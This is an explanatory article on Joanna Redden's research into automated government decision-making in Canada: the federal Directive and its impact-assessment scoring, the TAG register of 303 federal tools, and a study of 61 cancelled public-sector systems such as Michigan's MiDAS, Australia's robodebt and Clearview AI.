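# Joanna Redden's research on automated government decision systems in Canada

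## Redden's research and the federal rules on automated decisions

Joanna Redden is a professor in the Faculty of Information and Media Studies at Western University in London, Ontario. She studies how governments use data and automated systems, and what harm those systems do. In April 2024 her team launched the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register, a public list with 303 entries on automated tools in Canadian government. By then, the federal government had published only 18 assessments of its own systems under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making ("the Directive"). This policy tells federal departments what they must do before software makes or shapes their official decisions.

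Western News, the university's news service, says Redden studies datafication (the conversion of people's lives and behaviour into data that institutions can act on), politics, governance and social justice. She also co-founded and co-directs the Data Justice Lab, a research group that began at Cardiff University in Wales. Researchers on data justice treat the collection and use of data about people as a question of social justice. They examine who benefits from a system, who is harmed by its errors, and whether the people it affects have any say. Redden raised this last concern when she spoke to Western News about policy-making: "We want to ensure people's views are not only heard but responded to."

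Redden co-directs the Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies at Western with Alissa Centivany, Alison Hearn and Luke Stark. The centre grew out of Big Data at the Margins, a series of talks and panels on how data gathering and AI affect marginalized communities. It aims to study how digital technologies affect the people who use them, make those effects more transparent, and bring the findings to policy makers. It opened to the public in October 2024 with a talk by the journalist and activist Desmond Cole on facial recognition and surveillance in Canadian policing.

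### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive is an order from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, to the departments under it. It took effect in April 2019. Its scope depends on two definitions in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. Both a short list of hand-written rules and a machine-learning model can qualify, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the definition may also cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions. An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or a benefit.

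Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2025), the rules apply even when software only produces a score, a summary or a recommendation for an officer to consider. They cover tools that rank job applicants' resumés or estimate the probability of fraud in a transaction, and chatbots that advise officers on a course of action. They do not cover chatbots that point members of the public to government websites. They also exclude spam filters, cost calculations from published prices, and programs that apply an age limit exactly as a regulation states it, because none of these replaces anyone's judgment about a client.

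Much government AI, such as software that helps staff with research, brainstorming or program evaluation, is therefore outside the Directive because it plays no part in administrative decisions. Systems in a test environment are also exempt as long as their outputs don't affect real clients. But if a pilot's results are used in decisions about even a few actual applicants, the department has to comply.

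The guide puts the number of institutions covered by the Directive at about 97. The Canada Revenue Agency's founding statute keeps it outside the Directive, though Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy's guide for public servants, counts the agency among the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. The Directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, though compliance is encouraged as far as secrecy permits. The 2023 text also left out the Agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Directive places no obligations on provinces and municipalities, which run many of the services people use day to day.

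### From questionnaire to impact level

Before a covered system goes into use, the department responsible must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire about what the system might do. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes the federal AI Register of November 2025, by contrast, as a disclosure of systems in development or already in use.

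As of May 2026, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points, with up to 55 for data, 52 for impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation answers, which cover topics such as consultation, data quality, privacy and audit trails, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points deducts 15 percent from its raw score.

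The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

The deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, the department may take 15 percent off the risk score, which drops it to 76.5 points, or 45 percent. The system is then at Level II, where the 2023 text allows it to decide cases without a human.

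Under these weights, giving the gravest possible answer to every question about the decision and its impact on people would not be enough to make a system "high impact". Those answers would total 60 points, about 36 percent, and the system would need roughly 26 more from the other headings. In practice, a system that serious would probably score points for its data as well. Still, the level measures a mixture of things, and harm to the person affected makes up less than a third of it.

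Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, once at the start of design and again before launch. When they do not know an answer, the official instruction is to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department that has never looked into a possible problem may therefore receive fewer points, and possibly a lower rating, than one that looked and found it.

### What the levels require

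Under the 2023 text, departments at every impact level must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and tell clients about any existing way to challenge a decision. Other duties increase with the impact level.

A department does not have to give notice of a Level I system. From Level II up, it must announce in plain language, in every channel through which it delivers the service, that a decision will involve automation. At Levels III and IV, it must also publish documentation about the system.

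A Level I system requires only a published, general explanation of how it reaches common results. At Levels III and IV, the client must receive a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service.

Systems at Level II and above require peer review by at least one qualified outside expert, and those at Level IV require at least two. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.

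Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points where a human can intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

Under the 2023 text, Level I and II systems need no special approval. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the most senior civil servant in the department, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board. Button, writing before the June 2026 deadline for older systems, reports that Level II systems now need the deputy head's approval too, which would tighten the earlier rule.

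An Employment Insurance system shows how light the requirements are at the lowest level. Employment Insurance is a federal program that pays people who have lost their jobs, and the software sorts the program's workload so that active claims come first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system record a score of 30 and Level I. The government therefore did not have to notify claimants or have the system peer reviewed, although officers do recalculate a claim when a client asks about the file.

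*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a compliance framework from a Canadian vendor, uses software that triages visa applications as a hypothetical Level III case. Under the 2023 rules, an outside expert would have reviewed the system, and applicants would learn beforehand that automation was involved and could read about the system online. An officer would have to make the final decision, and any refusal would have to include an explanation of the system's role. The claimant in the Employment Insurance case has a right to almost none of these protections.

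Canada's immigration department rated a real system of that sort, its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, at Level II rather than Level III. The tool finds patterns in past applications that ended badly and flags new temporary-resident applications that match them, so that staff can verify those first. A copy of the assessment on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, shows a score of 34, even though the department answered that the algorithm would be a trade secret, which adds three points. Officers still make the decision, which may well justify a lower rating than Etemad's hypothetical. But the department rated its own tool, and that rating determined which safeguards applicants would get. Scores from different years are also hard to compare. On today's 169-point scale, 34 points would be 20 percent and Level I, so the department evidently used a version of the questionnaire with a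 smaller maximum.

### Who enforces the rules

The Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees these rules. It is part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which writes and oversees administrative rules for departments. The office also maintains the questionnaire and helps departments answer it. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask an internal board, the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, for an exception.

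The 2023 text sets no fixed penalty for non-compliance. The Treasury Board may take any measure it finds appropriate that the Financial Administration Act allows, and a general compliance framework lists possible consequences for institutions and individual officials. The government handles all of this internally. According to Button, the Directive's own periodic reviews have raised limitations including self-assessed impact levels and the lack of independent enforcement.

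The Directive itself gives people who are subject to a decision little recourse. It requires departments to tell them about any recourse that already exists, such as an appeal under the program's own law, but creates no new route. In *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, Karanicolas (2020) called the transparency provisions a "game-changer" for public debate. His two main criticisms were that the Directive's scope was too narrow and that it lacked a formal process for individuals and communities to report biased or otherwise faulty results. His view of the transparency provisions has held up only in part, because they can inform public debate only about systems for which departments publish something.

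### Revisions from 2019 to 2026

At first the Directive applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and to older systems once a department significantly changed what they did or whom they affected. The first review, in 2020–21, strengthened the provisions on transparency and quality assurance, and the second produced guidelines on interpreting the requirements.

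The third review went further, with changes that took effect on April 25, 2023. Catherine Luelo, then the government's Chief Information Officer, announced them in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The directive now covered decisions about the government's own employees, including hiring, performance management and security screening. Departments had to publish both the impact assessment and the peer review findings before launching a system, and they faced stricter rules on bias testing and explanation. New systems had six months to comply and existing ones a year.

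A fourth review followed, with a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. The proposals in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) suggest where officials thought the policy was weak. One would have required a senior official to approve a summary of how each system met the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Under the 2023 text, a department could launch a system without certifying anything to the Secretariat. Other proposals would have ended the exemption for Agents of Parliament, required departments to keep records of complaints and of cases where staff overrode the system, and dropped the duty to release source code. Officials also suggested a list of unacceptable uses, such as emotion recognition and social scoring.

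The Treasury Board Secretariat published the amended Directive in June 2025. *Policy Summer Reading List*, a notice published that week by the advertising industry association IAB Canada, lists continuing monitoring for bias and human rights effects among the Directive's key elements. According to the Government of Canada's 2026 account of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, departments must now approve their assessments as well as review and update them, and the questionnaire covers how a system performs for clients with different personal characteristics. The questionnaire also has more questions than the earlier version described in the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* entry, which had 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. The amended Directive has two reporting requirements, up from one in the 2023 text, which is consistent with the proposal for a compliance summary. The consultation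 papers proposed the ban on particular uses for a separate policy, the Directive on Service and Digital, and do not show that it was adopted.

Etemad and Button both say that systems from before June 24, 2025 had to meet the amended requirements by June 24, 2026. The official scope guide, issued on the day of the 2025 amendments, keeps the original cut-off of April 2020. Departments can still run a system without an impact assessment if they built it before then and have not significantly changed it since.

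## The TAG register and what it found

When Redden's team launched the TAG register in April 2024, the federal government had no complete public list of the automated tools its departments used. Redden had investigated the arrival of big data in Canadian governance in *Big Data as System of Knowledge* (2015). Her 2018 study, the register's forerunner, mapped how Canadian public bodies were adopting big data and how officials talked about it. According to *Bureaucratic Silences*, she combined freedom-of-information requests with counter-mapping, a method in which outsiders chart what official accounts leave out. The paper draws a common finding from the 2018 study and related work by Redden and colleagues in other countries: outsiders struggle to trace government algorithms because records are scattered, institutions are opaque and agencies volunteer little.

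### How the team compiled the register

The register follows a British model, described in the Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). The legal charity launched a database of 41 government algorithms in February 2023, and by October it had 55. An entry explains how the tool works, which factors it relies on, and any evidence that it treats groups unequally. It also includes a warning if the public body has not done a data protection or equality impact assessment. The charity built the database for lawyers, researchers, journalists, and people affected by a decision, who can't challenge a system they don't know about.

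Redden's team developed the Canadian version with the charity. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) names the developers as Redden, Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann, all researchers at the Starling Centre. The work took two years. According to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, a Canadian Press story from the week of the launch, the entries come from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests, which are formal requests under Canadian law for a public body's records.

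Each kind of source gives a partial view. The documents tabled in Parliament include departments' answers to members' written questions, which usually cover only what the member asked. In September 2023, a member asked every department which algorithmic impact assessments it had conducted. The reply in Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) gives the publication date and impact level of seven systems but omits the department's tools that had no assessment. A news story about a new pilot is good evidence that it began, but doesn't show whether it lasted.

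Many entries therefore identify little more than a public body and what it used automation for, though some also name the supplier. Redden told the Canadian Press that the available information often doesn't show when or why a system was introduced, whether it is still in place, what data it uses, or whether it has caused any problems. Without those details, the Canadian team would have trouble adding discrimination warnings like those in the British register.

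Redden and Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University, explained the register's aims in a 2024 article for The Conversation. They wanted to advance discussion of properly funded public registries covering both business and government, widen the debate about whether and where to use automated systems, and prompt more research on the systems' effects. They also wanted to show how little information the public has. Given that last aim, a blank in an entry is itself a result, although it does not show whether the department never recorded the detail or recorded it and kept it private.

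### What the 303 entries include

On April 10, 2024, the register contained 303 automated tools. Federal agencies accounted for 95 percent of them, or about 288, leaving about 15 from everyone else. The small number of non-federal tools probably reflects the team's sources more than actual use, because documents tabled in the federal Parliament rarely cover what a province or city has bought.

The best-documented example is in immigration. Since 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has used software to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which people from many countries need to visit Canada. The department's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says the system first handled applications from China and India, where volumes were high. Paul Daly (2023) describes the process in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence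 Use in the Government of Canada*. The software sets aside any application with a marker of complexity, such as travel with a minor, and sorts the rest into low, medium and higher complexity. It then automatically deems low-complexity applicants eligible, which means, among other things, that they are likely to leave Canada on time. Officers decide eligibility for all other applicants. An officer also checks every applicant's admissibility, which covers criminal records and security, and makes the final decision.

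The department says the software lets it assess simple files for eligibility 87 percent faster, and the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal, according to the department. During the pilot, officers checked the system by reviewing a random sample of about 10 percent of its automatic approvals without knowing how it had classified them. A spokesperson told the Canadian Press in 2024 that two of the 2018 visa pilots had become permanent.

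Several tools predict legal outcomes. Staff at the Canada Revenue Agency can enter the facts of a tax case and get a forecast, based on past decisions, of how a court would probably rule. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a federal funding agency, has similar software for labour relations disputes that also simulates how different facts might change the result. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the Revenue Agency had also used Microsoft's cloud software to run "sentiment analysis" on its internal audit reports.

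The Department of National Defence tried AI in hiring, with the stated aim of reducing bias. It used one platform to shortlist candidates for interviews and another to assess their personality, cognitive ability and social skills, and to match the candidates to profiles. According to a spokesperson, candidates gave explicit consent and humans made the decisions. The program ended in March 2021.

Police and border agencies use facial recognition. The Canada Border Services Agency told the Canadian Press that airport kiosks use it, on a voluntary basis, to help confirm travellers' identities. The RCMP, the federal police force, said it had used "face matching" on lawfully obtained internal data, and had used AI to identify child sexual assault material and help rescue victims. Redden pointed to wrongful arrests in the United States as a reason to question the technology. Daly adds a 2022 case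 in which the Federal Court criticized the border agency's apparent use of Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service, despite the risk of misidentification. This apparent use came to light through litigation.

Other entries concern wildlife. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency looks for invasive species by scanning a social network where people post sightings of plants and animals. Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses AI to find marine mammals in images from aircraft, drones and satellites.

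The list also includes abandoned projects. The Public Health Agency of Canada hired Advanced Symbolics, an Ottawa company, to analyse public social-media posts for warning signs of suicide in "hot spots" around the country. The agency told the Canadian Press that it dropped the project because of factors including cost and "methodologies", but did not say what was wrong with the methods. Health Canada still uses a simpler tool that searches online news for incidents involving consumer products.

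The Canadian Press could not establish what had happened to some pilot projects. A parliamentary document from January 2023 showed that the border agency was developing an algorithm to spot guns and gun parts in X-rays of mail, and that Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, was experimenting with AI-written briefing notes. Fifteen months later, Global Affairs did not answer questions. The border agency said it was following the technology closely but would not give details because they could make its enforcement less effective. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the workings of an X-ray algorithm secret, but it is weaker as a reason not to say whether the project still exists.

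### Why 303 tools had only 18 assessments

When the register launched, the government's own list of algorithmic impact assessments had 18 entries. With roughly 288 federal tools, that is about one assessment for every 16 tools.

The figure compares two separate lists, so it is not a compliance rate. Some assessed systems may be missing from the TAG register, and a single program may need more than one assessment. The official list is also lopsided, since the immigration department alone had published seven assessments by late 2023. Three of those covered systems that the department classed as not using AI.

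The Canadian Press asked the Treasury Board why its number was so much smaller than Redden's. A spokesperson replied that the Directive and its list are "specifically focused on uses of AI with direct impact on individuals or businesses", and that many federal applications have no such impact. Assuming all 18 assessed systems are among the 288, this explains the whole gap only if the other 270 tools did not need an assessment.

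The marine-mammal detector clearly supports the reply. The Directive does not apply to it because finding a whale in a photograph does not determine anyone's rights or benefits. It would apply only if the department used the detections to make decisions about particular people or companies. The tools that track invasive species and analyse audit reports seem similar, and the more such entries the register has, the less alarming the 6 percent is.

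Visa triage does affect individuals, and the official account of it also holds up. The Government of Canada's scope guide, published after the spokesperson's reply, clearly includes sorting applications by machine-defined complexity within the Directive's scope. On January 21, 2022, the immigration department published an assessment that rated the system Level II. Three days later, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022) announced that the system would now sort all temporary resident visa applications from outside Canada. By then it had been helping to decide real cases for about four years. The system was exempt because it predated the Directive's April 2020 cut-off, but under the current guide such an expansion would end the exemption.

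The reply is right about both tools, but some tools that directly affect people have no assessment for other reasons. The immigration department's inventory, the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, includes the electronic travel authorization, a permit that many visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. Software grants some of these permits with no officer involved. The department lists no assessment for the system because it built it before assessments were mandatory. The Revenue Agency's court-prediction tool falls outside the Directive because of the agency's founding statute, whatever its effect on taxpayers. National Defence's hiring program ended two years before the Directive covered hiring.

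Study permits are harder to classify. The register lists AI among the tools the immigration department uses to review applications from foreign students. A spokesperson replied that the department does not use it for "final decision-making", but the Directive also covers software that only assists an officer. In its inventory, the department describes its study permit triage as a set of rules, written by officers, that assigns files according to their "properties". It says no assessment is required because the tool neither makes nor recommends a decision. The government's scope guide seems to use a different test, which exempts simple legal criteria, such as age, but not rules that staff developed from their own experience and discretion. The department may still be right if the properties are simple facts of that kind, but the inventory does not list them.

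The Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy uses AI to flag debtors who may not be complying with the rules, and analysts then evaluate the flagged cases. Software that scores people for possible wrongdoing resembles several examples on the guide's list of covered systems. But here too it is hard to tell whether the office needed an assessment, because that depends partly on when it acquired or last changed the tool, and Redden found that dates were among the details most often missing.

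The official list has grown since then. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that in November 2024 the border agency released an assessment for Remote Reporting, a smartphone program separate from the airport kiosks. The agency tagged the program with the keywords "facial recognition" and "biometrics".

### What the count can establish

The register is strong evidence that federal bodies have tried automation on a wide range of work, including visas, insolvency filings, warship commands and whale counts. Few people outside government could have known this before April 2024. The register is also good evidence that public information is poor, since a team of researchers needed two years to assemble it and it still lacks basic facts.

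Official information also seems to be scarce in Britain. When the Public Law Project launched its database of 41 tools, the UK government had explained only six tools in current use through its own transparency scheme, about 15 percent as many. The British database concentrates on tools that make or inform decisions about sensitive matters such as policing, benefits and immigration, so a reply like the Treasury Board's would have been less convincing there. Counting only similar tools in Canada would have tested the Directive better than counting all 303.

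The number includes programs that had ended years earlier, so it does not measure current use. It also does not count breaches of the Directive. To show a breach, a researcher would need to know what the tool contributes to a decision, when the department acquired it, and whether the department has changed it since. The immigration department told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found it or any of its employees in non-compliance. Nothing in the register contradicts that, but a clean record is weaker evidence of compliance when the policy relies on self-assessment.

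The count of 303 appears to be the latest from Redden's team. In September 2025 Global News still described the database as launched the previous year, with hundreds of cases. Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official responsible for privacy and data, told Global News that projects had gone from a handful across government to a handful in every medium-sized or large department. RED FM's *Ottawa to create public registry of AI projects* (2025) quotes her as saying that there was no "full and complete list". Two months later the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register of more than 400 systems. The difference between the two totals does not measure growth, because the compilers used different sources and the older list included discontinued projects.

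### Daly's less alarmed reading

Daly, who holds a research chair in administrative law at the University of Ottawa, surveyed the federal government's use of AI a year before Redden's team launched its register and was less worried by what he found. He read the published impact assessments and, in 2021, searched the websites of federal departments. He included only tools used in dealings with the public and sorted them into seven groups. The three least harmful groups were tools that make online resources easier to use, models such as a satellite-based crop inventory, and performance tools such as software that predicts fatigue in aviation workers. He urged more caution about the other four groups, which direct enforcement, advise people on what they may qualify for, triage applications, and help decide eligibility.

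He concluded that technology "rarely, if ever" displaced human decision-making in the federal government. He saw no dystopia of machines making life-or-death decisions, but also little of the efficiency that enthusiasts had promised.

Redden and Daly were mostly answering different questions. She asked how much the public can find out about government automation, and he asked how far machines had taken over decision-making. A long list of tools is compatible with his answer if most of them have little to do with decisions, which is plainly true of some, such as the wildlife tools.

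Daly's evidence was narrower, though, and came largely from the departments themselves. ArriveCAN, the app that checked travellers' vaccination status during the COVID-19 pandemic, shows why that matters. Daly accepts the government's low impact rating because an officer could correct any error by hand and because the law, not the app, set the entry rules. Yet he also notes that a negative result could in practice keep someone off a plane, with no border officer present to fix a mistake. He calls his own map partial and says the public had less information about Chinook, a tool for processing visa applications. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Excel and contains no AI.

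"Rarely, if ever" also looks too strong given the immigration department's inventory. Like the travel authorization system, a temporary system for people fleeing the war in Ukraine could give final approval to some applications without an officer. Neither system could refuse an application. The department has consistently said that its systems never refuse anyone, and Daly's reading still holds for refusals.

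Daly explains how automating only approvals can still hurt the applicants who aren't automatically approved. The department uses a model built on past approvals to clear simple applications from Canadians sponsoring a spouse or partner for permanent residence. Couples with a conventional courtship, wedding and shared home are likely to pass easily, because past officers found such relationships easy to believe. Officers then see mainly the couples who don't fit this pattern, and may examine them more harshly than when they saw both kinds. To limit this risk, the department keeps the model's rules and analysis from its officers, and it later described a continuing check on whether officers reach the same positive findings as its systems. Measuring the harm would require refusal rates for unconventional couples from before and after the model was introduced, which neither Daly's paper nor an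 inventory like Redden's includes.

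## Evidence from systems that governments cancelled

The TAG register shows where Canadian governments have tried automation, but rarely whether it worked or whom it harmed. An earlier study, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), has some evidence on both questions. It identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or abandoned, and examines why. The Data Justice Lab did the research with support from the foundation Carnegie UK.

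The researchers wanted to know how such systems perform in practice. They argue that governments, technology firms and consultancies dominate public discussion of automation, while the public hears little about results. An abandoned system often leaves audits, court rulings and news reports that describe how it affected real cases.

### How the team found and coded the cases

Between February and September 2020, the team asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and searched news stories, government documents and organizations' websites. Redden and Anna Grant of Carnegie UK wrote in The MJ, a British magazine for local government, that the team had found more than 50 systems in six months. In a later article, *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, the researchers described the study as the first comprehensive overview of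 cancelled systems in Western democracies. They concede in the study that the list may not be exhaustive.

They wrote a short summary of each case, listed the factors that had contributed to the cancellations, and counted how often each appeared. One case could have several factors. They relied on published material at this stage, so they warn that some factors are hard to establish. It is easy to tell when a court ordered a system stopped, but harder to tell how much a newspaper story influenced an old decision.

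The team also studied 12 systems more closely, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people. Two officials declined to discuss SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, and all three people who did give interviews about it had worked on the campaign or lawsuit against it. As a result, the account explains the objections to SyRI much better than what officials hoped to gain from it.

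### The cancelled systems and the reasons

Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, 12 in welfare and benefits, 5 in child protection, 4 in education and 3 in immigration. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) put justice and policing at about half of the cases. Facial recognition accounts for 17 of the 32 policing and law cases, partly because the team counted a dozen US cities' bans separately, though it described them in one entry. Without those 17, policing and law would make up 15 of the remaining 44 cases, or about a third.

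Governments had put 31 of the systems into use before cancelling them. They cancelled nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases are bans or moratoriums that the team classed as pre-emptive, though some of the police forces involved may already have tried the technology. Excluding those bans and moratoriums, 31 of 43 cancellations, or 72 percent, came after the system was in use.

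| Factor in the decision | Cases, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
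| Other | 5 |
| Company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

In half of the cases, an agency doubted that the system worked. The developers of one British tool for predicting gun and knife violence had claimed it was up to 75 percent accurate. When West Midlands Police tested it, accuracy in their area was 14 to 19 percent, and after repairs it was 38 percent at best. The force never used it in active policing. In Sweden, an automated check on unemployment benefits got 10 to 15 percent of its decisions wrong, according to a 2018 review, and the government switched it off.

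Agencies had doubts about effectiveness more than twice as often as they did about privacy or fairness. These concerns are hard to separate, because an ineffective fraud detector also flags innocent people. Officials may also find it easier to admit that a system was poor value than that it discriminated. People also disagree about why some systems ended. The Los Angeles police chief said the force was giving up PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, because of the pandemic's effect on police finances. A campaigner against the program credited his group's organizing.

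Of the 19 legal cases, nine were bans passed by city councils and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded and one was still pending. The tenth concerned software that the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, a triage similar to Canada's. Campaigners argued that the software discriminated by nationality, and in August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office announced that it would stop using it.

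### Clearview AI and Canadian police

Eight of the 61 cases are Canadian, and three of those concern the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Its software compared a photograph of a face with more than three billion images that the company had collected from social media and other websites without users' consent.

The New York Times reported on Clearview in January 2020. That month the Toronto police told CBC News that they used facial recognition but not Clearview. But some officers had been trying it out in October 2019, in what the force later called informal testing. Chief Mark Saunders ordered them to stop on February 5, after learning of it. Civil liberties groups and the privacy commissioner raised concerns, and the force asked Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner and the Crown Attorney's Office to help review whether the technology was appropriate for police work.

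Other police forces had also tried the software. Using data from BuzzFeed News, the Toronto Star identified at least 34 in Canada that had obtained log-ins and searched the database, most of them probably on free trials. The RCMP had signed a contract. It said its child exploitation unit had used the software for about four months and a few other units had used it in criminal investigations. The RCMP had earlier denied using facial recognition, but The Tyee, a Canadian news site, used access-to-information records to show that this was false.

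Canadian privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation of Clearview in February 2020, in response to the news reports. A week later the federal commissioner announced a separate investigation of the RCMP. In July the company told the commissioners that it would stop offering facial recognition in Canada, and the RCMP suspended its contract. Redden and colleagues think the investigations probably drove police away from Clearview but say it is hard to be sure. The outcome was also limited, because the Toronto police still had a facial recognition system from another supplier, NEC.

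Reporters and regulators ended the use of Clearview within about six months of the first story. A public register might not have revealed it any sooner, since a police force can't list a trial that its chief doesn't know about. The case also shows that the study's totals can be misleading, because the team counted the decisions by Toronto, the RCMP and the company as three separate cases. It counted New Jersey's moratorium on the same software, which followed the same New York Times article, as a fourth.

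### False fraud accusations in Michigan

The people of Michigan had a much harder time stopping MiDAS, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013. The software administered unemployment benefits and decided who had committed fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers'. Claimants reported their work weekly but employers reported quarterly, so the software spread each quarterly total evenly over the weeks.

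A person might have earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and then truthfully reported no income. MiDAS would have spread those earnings evenly across the quarter, at $300 a week, and treated the later reports of zero as possible fraud.

The software then sent a notice to the claimant's account with the agency, not to a personal email address. Anyone who did not respond within ten days automatically received a demand for repayment, plus a penalty of four times the amount. No other state had a penalty above 150 percent. After a 30-day appeal period, Michigan could take the person's wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that in most cases from 2013 to 2015 no human had reviewed the file at any stage.

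The state's auditor general found 40,000 false fraud cases and an error rate of 93 percent. The agency was also ignoring 96 percent of callers. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency's account for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $68.8 million in 2014, although some of that growth may predate MiDAS.

People the agency had wrongly accused went to a legal clinic and community groups, which asked the US Department of Labor to investigate. Lawyers filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and that September the agency stopped making automated fraud findings. A settlement in January 2017 required human oversight, and the legislature put a similar rule into law that year. Even so, in March 2020 the director of a university law clinic told state senators that Michigan was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had accused. The state kept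 using the software for other work.

### How harm arises and who has to stop it

Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, its "robodebt" scheme also relied on averaged income to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, so it misjudged those with part-time or seasonal work. The government had also stopped having officials check each mismatch. Debt notices rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients had 21 days to correct the record, sometimes with paperwork from seven years earlier. After campaigns, official reviews and a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid, a court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019. The government later announced that it would repay A$721 million.

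Both systems did this damage with simple arithmetic that did not fit how people with irregular work earn money, and both agencies had removed the human check that might have caught the error. The accused had to find it themselves, often with little money and no access to the information behind the accusation. Redden and colleagues call this a presumption of guilt, and ask why the same governments had not built systems that automatically send notices of tax evasion or insider trading.

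People objected to SyRI even where it had accused nobody. It combined data on work, benefits, property and debts to pick out addresses with a higher risk of fraud, and authorities used it in areas with many marginalized residents, who could be listed without knowing it. A trade union held public meetings in two Rotterdam communities, and the mayor stopped using the system there. The union, several rights groups and two authors also sued the Dutch state. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, then about six years old, violated the right to private life. The responsible minister did not appeal and said the system had not been effective anyway.

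Los Angeles County avoided this kind of harm by first testing its program on past reports of abuse and neglect. The program, which scored the risk of a tragic outcome for a child, reportedly had a false-positive rate of 95 percent. An official said this could overwhelm the child-protection system, and the county dropped the program without using it on an actual case.

Hackney, a London borough, ran its pilot on real families, using software that drew on school, health and housing records to give social workers a monthly list of 10 to 20 families who might need help. The council did not tell families that it was using their data, and the supplier argued that telling them would make the system less useful. Alerts reportedly led to early support for 400 families, but the council dropped the system in 2019 because the data were too limited and uneven. In *Data Scores as Governance*, a 2018 report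 on how public services score citizens, Redden, Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Harry Warne had noted that there was little information about how the system affected families and decision-makers.

Redden and Brand have also worked on the Data Harm Record, a collection of published accounts of harm from data systems. Like the study of cancellations, it can include only harm that somebody has noticed and written about.

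### The limits of evidence from failures

The study's dependence on published accounts affects its findings about who stops a system. The team found many cases through journalists and civil society groups, then counted media investigation and civil society criticism among the most common factors in cancellations. Systems that agencies dropped quietly are less likely to be in the sample. For example, two British councils quietly dropped software that rated the risk of benefit claims, and the team knew about it only from anonymous interviews for another project.

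The study also has no comparison group. To learn whether criticism leads to cancellation, researchers would need to examine systems that survived criticism too. One possible starting point among the study's cases is PRECOBS, software that predicts burglaries. The German state of Baden-Württemberg abandoned it after a four-year trial and the Swiss canton of Solothurn decided against it, while police in three other Swiss cantons were using it. The study does not compare these forces, but doing so might show why some used the software and others rejected it.

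Some entries are hard to call cancelled decision systems. Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll software, left about 150,000 employees with wrong or late pay, but its entry describes no shutdown. Another entry covers an Australian hospital records project that went far over budget, and a third covers a US software company that decided not to renew its contracts with immigration and border agencies after employees and customers protested.

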